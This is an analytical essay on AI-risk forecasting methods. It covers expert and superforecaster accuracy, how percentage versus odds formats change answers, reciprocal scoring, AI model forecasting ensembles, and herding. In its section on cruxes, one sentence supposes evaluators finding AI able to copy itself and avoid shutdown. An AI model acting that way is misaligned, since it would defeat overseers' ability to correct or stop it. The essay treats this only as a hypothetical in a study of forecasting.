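Refusals are a much smaller problem for LEAP's superforecasters, since the organisers invited 67 and have a panel of 60. The main concern is that they earned the title on short-run questions. Over a year or two, governments usually stay in power and wars usually don't start, so a forecaster who tends to expect little change will often do well. The same habit could lead them to misjudge what AI will do over 75 years.

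A forecaster's record on short questions may also fail to show that they underestimate rare events. Suppose two forecasters answer 50 unrelated questions about events that each have a 1% chance of happening. One correctly says 1% every time, and the other says 0.1%. There is about a 60% chance that none of the events happens, and then the forecaster who was wrong by a factor of ten gets the better score.

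The difference in their scores would be tiny, so questions like these would rarely determine who became a superforecaster. The calculation therefore shows only that superforecasters' records are weak evidence about whether they underestimate rare events. Superforecasters also don't always expect less change than the experts. On LEAP, they gave a slightly higher chance than the experts that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050.

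Not all successful forecasters have low estimates of AI risk. A contributor to the online discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* points out that Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, gave much higher estimates in September 2022. The contributor also thinks a representative sample of AI experts would have given lower estimates than the tournament's experts did. If both points are right, recruiting different people could have made the gap between experts and forecasters much smaller.

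One remedy is to recruit good forecasters from several communities and report each community's forecasts separately. Another is to test superforecasters over longer periods, which the Forecasting Research Institute has begun by collecting forecasts that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050. Researchers will eventually be able to see whether people who were accurate early on stayed accurate, but the full comparison will take decades.

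### Percentages and odds

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. The graduates' median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI, close to the experts' estimates of 6% and 3%.

The organisers then gave people from the same sample a follow-up survey with a different answer format. Respondents first saw ten example probabilities, most of them chosen to illustrate unlikely events. The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then estimated the chance of extinction by filling in X in "1-in-X".

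| Public's median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds | Percentage estimate divided by odds estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

A change this large suggests that most of these people didn't have a definite probability in mind. They may have thought extinction was possible but very unlikely, then looked for a number that sounded right. An answer of 1% or 2% sounds small, but 2% sounds alarmingly high when written as "1 in 50".

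But the follow-up survey changed both the response format and the examples, so it can't show which was responsible. Respondents may have anchored on the examples, since both medians are within a factor of three of the 1-in-10-million chance of becoming president. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested presenting the same rare events as percentages and, separately, using odds with more familiar events, such as rolling a five on a die. Organisers could randomly assign people to one of four versions, combining either percentages or odds with either rare or familiar examples. Comparing the four medians would show how much each change mattered.

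The odds look much too low to be a reliable measure of the public's true opinion, though the percentages may have been much too high. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural causes alone at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. The public's odds for extinction from all causes combined were about 650 times lower.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this test with experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought the effect would be smaller for both groups, because most of the experts had already formed opinions about the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but an effect much smaller than 600,000-fold could still matter a great deal.

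One reader imagined a case in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000. Applied to the tournament's forecasts of AI extinction, this would reduce the superforecasters' 0.38% to 0.00038% and the experts' 3% to 0.0003%, making the experts slightly less worried than the superforecasters. There is no evidence that the effect is anywhere near this large, but it would be easy to test by randomly assigning experts to answer in percentages or odds. The institute has started a project on forecasting low probabilities that would be a natural place for this test.

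### Information that everyone receives

Organisers often give participants background information to save them hours of searching. This can make forecasts more accurate, but any mistake in the information will affect the whole panel. The tournament's participants received earlier expert estimates of the risks where these existed, so even their private first forecasts may have started from some of the same numbers.

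An error in the background information given with a question can affect the forecasts, as one LEAP question shows. When the organisers asked what share of American working hours AI would assist in 2030, they told everyone that the current figure was about 2%. The economists behind this estimate later revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. LEAP's median expert forecast 18%. An expert who reached that figure by expecting a ninefold increase would have said about 37% if the starting figure had been 4.1%, while one who added 16 percentage points would have said about 20%.

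Nobody can tell which method the experts used, or whether the baseline influenced them. Organisers could test for that influence by showing the baseline to a random half of the panel. Or they could hold the data back until everyone has made a first estimate, as Hemming and colleagues advise for the IDEA protocol.

Leaving information out can also cause problems. Saeri and colleagues only briefly described the "pragmatic" efforts governments and companies might make against AI risks, because they worried that details such as a spending target would anchor the experts. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined very different policies. They also tested their severity scale on six experts who thought aloud while using it, then raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because losses from some risks already exceeded $10 billion a year. This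 kind of test takes little effort and catches many problems, but it didn't catch all of them here, since a loss of $50 billion now falls in a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic".

### The question LEAP reported incorrectly

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can write prize-worthy novels and do years of research in days or weeks. Members predicted what percentage of the LEAP panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of what had happened. Their average prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%. The original report by Murphy and colleagues described this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

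These aren't the same thing. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate has an 80% chance of winning the election. After another reader noticed the problem, a critic who writes online as titotal published an analysis of how the two numbers could differ. If p is the chance of rapid progress, a is the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" if it happens, and b is the share that will choose it otherwise, then

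expected share choosing "rapid" = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. LEAP scores answers to its question by squared error, so her best answer is the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid", which is about 36%.

The reported 23% is consistent with a wide range of beliefs about AI. An expert who gave that answer and expected the same voting pattern must put the chance of rapid progress at only about 4%. If she expected shares of 60% and 10% instead, she must put it at 26%. Her answer is sure to match her own probability of rapid progress only if she expects the panel to be unanimous and correct.

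Titotal doubted that many people had worked this out mid-survey. The question and its scenarios took up more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some members probably gave their own probability of rapid progress while others predicted the vote, so the average may combine answers to different questions.

The institute accepted the criticism and corrected the report, which now says the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The correction fixed the description but did not show how each person had understood the question. Copies with the old wording are still online.

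Karger defended the question itself. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, he argued, so the organisers need the panel's vote to score the forecasts. The vote also prevents a stubborn member from being scored as right just for insisting that progress was rapid. He added that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had other evidence behind it. Titotal agreed that one flawed question out of 18 didn't discredit the report, but thought this one was among the most important because few of the others asked about AI progress in general.

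Titotal suggested asking experts first for their own probability of each scenario, which nobody could score, and then for a prediction of the panel's vote, which the institute could score in 2030. This would take a little more time, but each answer would have a clear meaning. In another case, the institute excluded a question about AI in schools after finding that forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

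A summary can give the wrong impression of people's answers even when they understood the question. The median superforecaster on LEAP expected AI to beat the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to a blog post that called the superforecasters the "most bullish group", because many of them had explained that the benchmark's design favoured AI, so passing it would mean less than it seemed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in this argument, but the institute's full report included the caveat that the blog post left out.

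The reader who first noticed the error in the scenario question also thought the scenarios were too optimistic. Even the slow one included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Someone who expected much less progress could only choose "slow", and the set of scenarios may have made rapid progress seem more normal. The institute could test this by offering a random half of the panel a fourth scenario with almost no progress. Its staff largely defended their wording, but they have said that LEAP includes experiments on framing and that they plan to publish more about them.

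## Can forecasting records or peer prediction show whom to trust?

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. (The tournament had 59 questions, so the count of 172 presumably treats each date as a separate question.) The most accurate forecasters disagreed about the long-run risks, so the record can't yet show whom to trust about AI catastrophe. If they had agreed, their view would have deserved extra weight. Paying people to predict each other's forecasts is another method. It produces a score within days, but it can't detect a mistake that everybody shares.

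### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group was only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. An organiser would therefore have gained much more by combining forecasts than by choosing the most accurate group.

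The participants clearly had some relevant knowledge, since a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the difference between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. There was only weak evidence that even the median forecast beat the first rule, and none that it beat the second. Such rules do well when questions concern unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, as many of these did.

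The two groups differed more on AI. These are the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
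| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Someone who began by trusting both groups equally should now trust the experts more about AI benchmarks, but how much more depends on how closely the four results in the table are related. If they were unrelated, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the odds would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four largely reflect language models improving faster than people expected. If we count them as a single surprise, the odds are only about 2.5 to 1.

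The experts did worse on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, which may partly explain why the two groups' overall scores were so close.

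The institute also divided participants into four groups by their short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Skill at short-run questions may have little to do with judging the risk of extinction, but luck also affects scores based on so few questions and can hide a real relationship. If luck accounted for nine tenths of the variance in the scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.1, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 169 people.

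More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so the result could help show which group had the more accurate view of AI progress. Reaching 2030 without an AI catastrophe would be very weak evidence, because the tournament's AI specialists gave that a 99.65% chance and the superforecasters 99.99%. It should raise the odds in favour of the superforecasters by only about a third of one percent.

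### Forecasts of AI up to late 2026

In 2025, LEAP's members forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 60% chance, while a quarter of the experts gave it more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Two organisations that support the proof checker Lean endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

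A forecast of 60% is decent for something that happened, but the experts got the timing wrong. Spread evenly over about 15 years, 60% comes to roughly 6% a year. Even someone who said 81% would have given only about 10% to any particular year. The event also remained unexpected until very late. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, still saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

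In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a longer list of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Todd, who belongs to LEAP, included his own forecasts, several of which also predicted slower progress than occurred. The table adds the LEAP experts' forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
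|---|---|---|
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Around 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Best FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 (median LEAP expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task that AI can do with 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
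| Share of work tasks that AI assists | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Lists like this exaggerate how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. A forecast of what AI will achieve by 2030 can prove too low in 2026 but can't prove too high until 2030, so a tally taken before then will find the forecasts that were too low first. The forecast of work tasks avoids this problem because its deadline has passed, and it was also too low. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

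Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that experts underestimated it somewhat less, and that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The company leaders therefore have the best record, but only at predicting how fast AI improves, not whether it will kill anyone. LEAP's experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe much more likely, so people who expected slow progress have a reason to raise their estimates of that risk. How far they should raise them depends on the arguments about danger that the two sides still dispute.

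The record also shows correlated errors. On each of the tournament's AI benchmarks, both the experts and the superforecasters gave less than a 50% chance that AI would score as high as it did, so both underestimated progress. Averaging their forecasts for the four AI results therefore doesn't cancel the error, and the average of about 17% is worse than the experts' 24.6%. Both groups also expected hydrogen prices to fall faster than they did, and their average forecast of $4.00 is worse than the superforecasters' $4.50. The groups disagreed but erred in the same direction, and nobody could have measured that shared error before the outcomes were known.

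### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring is a method for questions whose answers will arrive too late to reward anyone, or never. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing forecasters with strong records into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster then predicts the median forecast of the other team and earns more for coming closer to it. If f is the forecast and m is the other team's median, the payment is

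payment = A − B(f − m)²

where A is the largest possible prize and B sets the penalty for missing. Suppose A is $100 and B is $1 per squared percentage point. A forecaster thinks the other team's median for some disaster is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. Her best answer is 5%, which misses by three points either way and pays $91. If she answers 2%, she gets either $100 or $64, an average of $82.

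This version of the formula would work badly for forecasts of human extinction. A forecaster who says 0.1% when the other team's median is 1% is off by a factor of ten but loses only 81 cents. Organisers could fix this by measuring the distance between the logarithms of the two forecasts.

The payment doesn't depend directly on the truth, so people need some other reason to answer accurately. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post about the method, explains the idea with a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on because each expects the others to choose it. If everyone expects the others to try to be accurate, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

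But forecasters can also match one another without giving their best estimates. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Each answer is stable once everyone has chosen it, because anyone who changes loses the prize. Now suppose one forecaster always does the serious work, the other two know this, and all three expect serious work to lead to the same answer. The other two can then win only by doing the serious work as well. This is why the method needs forecasters with good records and a reputation for effort.

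The main test of the method used questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive prizes for being close to the true answers, for being close to a panel of 17 superforecasters, or by lottery. They standardised each person's squared error so that the lottery group's mean was zero, with lower scores being better. The median score was −0.53 for those rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the superforecasters and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of forecasts, those rewarded for accuracy did slightly but significantly better than those rewarded for matching (−0.61 against −0.51).

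Reciprocal scoring gets people to try, with little or no loss of accuracy on these questions. The experiment doesn't show that it would work as well for extinction. The 17 superforecasters whom participants had to match were themselves competing for accuracy prizes, so they had a reason to predict the real answers. On extinction questions, each team can only try to match the other team's forecasts.

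The second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two separate teams of experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how 13 policies would change that number. Each person's bonus depended on the other team's medians. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Some rankings fit later research, such as the low rank of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. The highest-ranked single policy was a three-week stay-at-home order, for which the later evidence is weaker.

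The forecasts of total deaths could be checked directly, and they were much too low. The pooled median forecast was 280,000 deaths for 2020, when almost 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when nearly 317,000 had died by the end of September. Two teams that never spoke to each other can agree closely on which policies work even when their combined forecast of deaths is too low by a factor of almost three.

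### Does the payment reward the common view?

One objection is that people will report what they think others believe, even if they think the others are wrong. Under the $100 formula, someone who believes the risk is 12% but is sure the other team's median will be 5% expects to earn $100 for saying 5% and $51 for saying 12%. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, seven of the 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, although they put the difference at only about 15% on average.

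Karger and colleagues reply that a forecaster has no reason to expect bias from people with excellent records. They also consider a forecaster who has found evidence that the other team may have missed. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, so the forecaster should use it. This works for evidence that is fairly easy to find. If each person's chance is 1%, the whole team will miss it about 60% of the time, and the forecaster does better by ignoring it.

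They also give a mathematical model in which people report honestly. Each forecaster receives private evidence that is right on average, with errors that are independent of everyone else's, and there is no other information. A forecaster's best guess about the truth is then the same as her best guess about the others' average, so the prize gives her no reason to change her answer. But on a panel about AI, the errors may not be independent. If all the evidence is too high by the same amount, the forecasts will be too high as well, and the forecasters will still receive the prize.

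Information that everyone has read causes further trouble. Suppose a famous book puts the risk at 10%, and a forecaster has private evidence, just as reliable, that points to 2%. Her best estimate of the truth is halfway between, at 6%. She cares equally about being right and about matching the others. Let w be the weight that other people give to their own private evidence, with the rest going to the book. She doesn't know their evidence, but her best guess about its average is her own estimate of the truth, which is half private evidence and half book. Her weight on her private evidence is therefore

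½ × ½ + ½ × (w/2) = ¼ + w/4

If everyone reasons this way, her weight is also w, and solving w = ¼ + w/4 gives w = 1/3. She then reports about 7.3% instead of 6%. If she cares only about the prize, w falls to zero. She and everyone else then report the book's 10%, and the organiser learns nothing that wasn't in the book. In this model, reciprocal scoring makes people's errors more correlated because it rewards them for relying on information they share.

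The tournament's organisers avoided much of this problem by keeping participants' own long-run estimates separate from the predictions they were paid for. Those predictions also measured each person's intersubjective accuracy, or how well they predicted other participants' forecasts. Participants with higher intersubjective accuracy on AI tended to give lower estimates of risk, at least in the sense that the most worried participants overestimated how worried everyone else was.

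The less worried people may be better judges, but they would also score well if everyone assumed that others think as they do. In that case, the score would measure how typical a person's opinion is. The superforecasters' median estimate for the risk of extinction from AI was 0.38%. Someone who believes 0.5% would predict that median closely, while someone who believes 20% would miss it by a factor of about 50, whatever the true risk is. On a panel with a median of 20%, the worried person would score better.

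Scoring in percentage points biases the comparison further. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and expects others to agree would underestimate the median of 0.38% by a factor of 3,800, but their scored error would be less than half a percentage point.

Karger and colleagues, who invented reciprocal scoring, wrote in their 2022 report on existential risk that such measures deserve credibility only when they reduce noise, reduce bias or help predict real outcomes. Researchers could use the tournament's resolved questions to test the last of these. They could check whether participants who predicted others' forecasts well in 2022 also made better forecasts of what happened by 2025, after allowing for how typical their own opinions were. If they did, their lower estimates of AI risk would deserve more attention.

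### Four AI models and a median

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces another possible source of independent judgment, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). This dashboard, launched in September 2026, publishes the median forecast of four AI models. At launch, the median chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The models run again every week, and each chooses its own web searches and reads its own sources, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

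The four models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so the other two forecasts must both be between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three models therefore gave similar forecasts, and Opus 5 gave a much lower one. Fable 5.1's forecast was at least three times as high as Opus 5's, although the same company made both models.

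There is some reason to trust AI models as forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though the human forecasts dated from 2024. In a separate contest that summer, AI systems and ten professional forecasters answered the same questions. The professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

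Some of the models' success may come from human forecasts. On ForecastBench's market questions, the prompts include a recent price from a prediction market or forecasting site. The superforecasters also saw these prices. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price in their prompts, and that none demonstrably beat it. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price exactly would have scored 70.9. The baseline models have no search tools, so AIRO's models should depend less on a price.

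The models' errors also tend to coincide. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human crowds. At 0.77, four models would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. That estimate is probably too low, because even perfect forecasters miss in the same direction when an event is truly unpredictable, and because the three models tested are much older than AIRO's. But AIRO's selection rule doesn't help, since it takes the most capable models, one from each family, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

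A weaker model that makes different mistakes could add more than a fifth model of the same kind. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Grok 4 was third in accuracy but was the hardest member of the best ensemble to replace, because its forecasts differed most from the rest. This benefit has limits. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest did far worse than the ten best. AIRO could reasonably add one strong model from a third company, but probably shouldn't add many weak ones.

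AI models also seem to have the same trouble as humans in forecasting AI. Alexander calls the field a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well on other subjects have repeatedly underestimated its progress. AIRO's models also estimate the risk if AI improves faster than expected, and their estimates for 2030 were 1.42 times as high under that assumption. Alexander reports that in tests about a year earlier, AI models were significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

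AIRO's 6% is three times the LEAP experts' 2%, which shows that the models weren't simply copying the experts, but not that their judgments are independent of human ones. The models learned from text that includes decades of argument about AI risk, and a model that searches the web for the chance of an AI catastrophe may well find LEAP's results, the tournament's medians or AIRO's own dashboard. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends that studies using several AI agents report how much the agents' evidence overlaps.

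The institute could measure part of this dependence with the kind of paired test that ForecastBench uses for market prices. It could run each model many times and, in half of the runs, block every page that contains an estimate of AI risk. If the forecasts stayed near 6% without those pages, the models would at least not be copying numbers they had just read. The test couldn't remove the influence of what they learned in training.

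## What does lasting disagreement reveal about independence and herding?

The two sides of the AI debate argued for four months in the 2022 tournament and two more in the 2023 collaboration, and their views barely moved. Such lasting disagreement is good evidence that people did not herd towards one common answer, since herding would have brought the two sides closer together. It does not show that they judged independently, because members of each side could still have copied one another a great deal.

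### What a lasting gap rules out

Herding across the whole tournament was weak at most. The AI specialists' initial median forecast for AI extinction was 12 times the superforecasters', and this ratio fell to 7.9. If everyone had moved halfway towards one common figure on a logarithmic scale, it would have fallen to √12, or about 3.5. The actual change closed only about a sixth of the gap on that scale, and news or dropout may explain some of it.

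The gap between camps is much less informative about herding within them. Three specialists might privately say 1%, 3% and 9%, while three superforecasters say 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.9%. If each group talks among itself and everyone adopts the group's median, the specialists will all say 3% and the superforecasters will all say 0.3%. Six opinions will have become two, but the medians will still be ten times apart, so comparing only the medians would not reveal the herding. This could have happened in the tournament, where participants spent a stage with teammates from their own group before they met the other side.

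Researchers can look for herding by comparing the spread of forecasts within each camp before and after discussion. In the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned group's forecasts ran from 4% to 65% at the start and from 2.4% to 55% at the end, so the ratio of highest to lowest rose from 16 to 23. The sceptics' range went from 0.0000001%–3% to 0.0001%–2%. Their ratio fell, but almost entirely because the lowest forecast rose, and one sceptic's forecast rose only because of a typing error. This measure is crude because each range depends on two people. Still, there is no sign that the concerned group herded during those eight weeks.

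Copying from before a study is harder to detect, because the first estimates already reflect it. One clue is whether people in a camp interpret possible events in the same way. On nine of the cruxes, the concerned participants all agreed about whether the event would make them more or less worried, while the sceptics gave more varied answers and often said it would make no difference. The concerned group may have had a common theory of the danger, which its members could have got from the same books or worked out separately. But they disagreed about how they would react if evaluators found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Some would be more worried, and others would be relieved that the evaluators had caught it in time.

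### Two camps and eighty people

A simple model shows how much a divided panel is worth. Each person's error is the sum of a camp error, which everyone in the camp shares, and a personal error. On a logarithmic scale, an error of 1 means being wrong by a factor of ten. Suppose the camp errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the personal errors 0.5. (These values are only illustrative.) If n people come in equal numbers from k camps, and the camps' errors are independent of each other, then

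variance of the average = 1²/k + 0.5²/n

| Panel | Typical error of the average | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 1.12 | 13 |
| 80 people from one camp | 1.00 | 10 |
| 2 people, one from each of two camps | 0.79 | 6.2 |
| 80 people, 40 from each of two camps | 0.71 | 5.1 |
| 80 people, 20 from each of four camps | 0.50 | 3.2 |

The average judgment of eighty people from one camp is only slightly better than a single member's, because averaging cancels their personal errors but not the ones they share. The average of two people from different camps is better than that of all eighty. An organiser who already has one camp on the panel should therefore look for a second camp before adding more members of the first.

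The camps also need equal weight. If 70 of the 80 people come from one camp and everyone counts equally, the typical error is 0.89. Averaging each camp separately and then averaging the two results brings it back to 0.71.

A second camp helps less if its errors resemble the first camp's. Two camps can be far apart and still both be too low or both too high. If their typical errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5, the average of the two camps has a typical error 0.87 times as large as one camp's. Some correlation seems likely for AI, since both sides of the tournament underestimated how fast it would progress.

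When two camps disagree, at least one must be wrong by some minimum amount. The tournament's final medians for AI extinction were 3% and 0.38%, a ratio of 7.9, so whatever the best estimate is, at least one median must be off by a factor of at least √7.9, or 2.8. For the collaboration's 20% and 0.12%, the minimum is a factor of 13. Agreement sets no such minimum, because both camps could settle on the same figure and be wrong by any amount.

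### Aumann's agreement theorem

People can judge well and still end up agreeing. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people must assign the same probability to an event if they start with the same prior, revise it by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates. A prior is the set of probabilities they hold before either sees any private evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. The result holds even if they have seen different evidence and never discuss it.

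Suppose Ana and Ben both start with a 10% probability that a company has covered up an accident, or odds of 1 to 9. Each then interviews one of two unconnected employees. What Ana hears is nine times as likely if there was a cover-up, so her odds become 1 to 1, or 50%. What Ben hears is three times as likely if there wasn't, so his odds become 1 to 27, or about 3.6%. They then tell each other only their new probabilities. Ana knows where Ben started, so she can work out that his interview counted against a cover-up by a factor of three, and Ben can do the same for hers. Both multiply the original odds by nine, divide by three, and get 1 to 3, or 25%.

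One exchange isn't always enough to reach agreement, but in 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that if the possible evidence is finite, two such people will eventually agree by repeatedly announcing their revised estimates. Ana and Ben aren't herding when they do this, because each learns something new about the evidence from the other's number, though from outside they would look just like a Delphi panel herding towards the middle. Their final estimates are better than their first ones, even though they are completely dependent on each other.

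Ideal reasoners with a common prior would converge, so lasting disagreement shows only that at least one of Aumann's conditions doesn't hold. It can't be a mark of good independent judgment. In the studies of AI risk, probably none of the conditions held fully.

The assumption of a common prior fails most obviously. Rosenberg and colleagues say that the two groups "started with different priors". If Ana didn't know whether Ben had started at 10% or 1%, she couldn't even infer from his 3.6% whether his interview had made him more or less suspicious.

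Participants also didn't always reason consistently. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped thirteen conditional forecasts, about 2% of the total, because they were logically incoherent. That is a small share, but people can give coherent answers and still not follow Bayes' rule when they revise them.

Common knowledge was nearly impossible in the tournament, where replies often took more than a week and half the experts left. The collaboration came closer, since 22 people spent two months reading each other's forecasts and reasons. But knowing someone's estimate helps only if you trust the reasoning behind it, and the groups largely didn't trust each other's reasoning. A sceptic with the alias Gus wrote of a group of alignment researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me", and doubted that a change in their views would be a reason for Gus to change too.

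### Four explanations and what they predict

Two camps could keep disagreeing for several reasons. They may start from different assumptions about the world, or they may never have really engaged with each other's arguments. People may look mainly for evidence that confirms what they already believe, or they may stay loyal to their camp whatever the evidence. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations.

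| Explanation | First estimates | Spread within camps | Short-run forecasts | Response to new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different starting assumptions | Far apart | Little change | Similar, if the assumptions concern the far future | If only the priors differ, both camps' odds change by the same factor |
| Too little engagement | Far apart | Wide, with better-informed people nearer the other camp | Different where one side lacks knowledge | Large changes when people meet a new argument |
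| Search for confirming evidence | Furthest apart where nobody can check | Little change, or more extreme answers | Similar, because mistakes would be embarrassing | Each camp accepts what suits it |
| Loyalty to a camp | Close to the camp's known position | Narrow, and narrower once members see each other's answers | Different only on questions the camp cares about | People move when their camp moves |

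All four are compatible with a large gap in the private first estimates, so the tournament's twelvefold gap can't help us choose between them. The other columns are more useful for that.

### Did the two sides engage too little?

The tournament's participants probably kept disagreeing partly because they engaged little with each other's arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one participant, Peter McCluskey, who had mostly forgotten that smart people regarded recent AI advances as hype and was "unprepared to explain" why he disagreed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many of them knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least worried. Learning the arguments may have made the better-informed experts more worried, or they may have learned the arguments because they were already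 worried. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

The explanation fits the 2023 collaboration much less well. The sceptics worked for a median of 80 hours, and their median estimate barely moved. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger asks whether critics think participants would have agreed after 1,000 hours, and says there is no evidence of that. He is right, though nobody has tried it. The sceptics, who had a reading list and sessions with specialists, also had to do more than the concerned group. The study is therefore a better test of whether sceptics needed to hear more about the danger than of whether the concerned group needed to hear more from sceptics.

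Lack of general competence is an even weaker explanation for the disagreement, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were similarly accurate in the short run.

### Did they start from different assumptions?

If the camps had different priors but agreed about what each piece of evidence meant, new evidence would multiply both camps' odds by the same factor. Forecasts of how people would respond to the cruxes allow a rough test of this.

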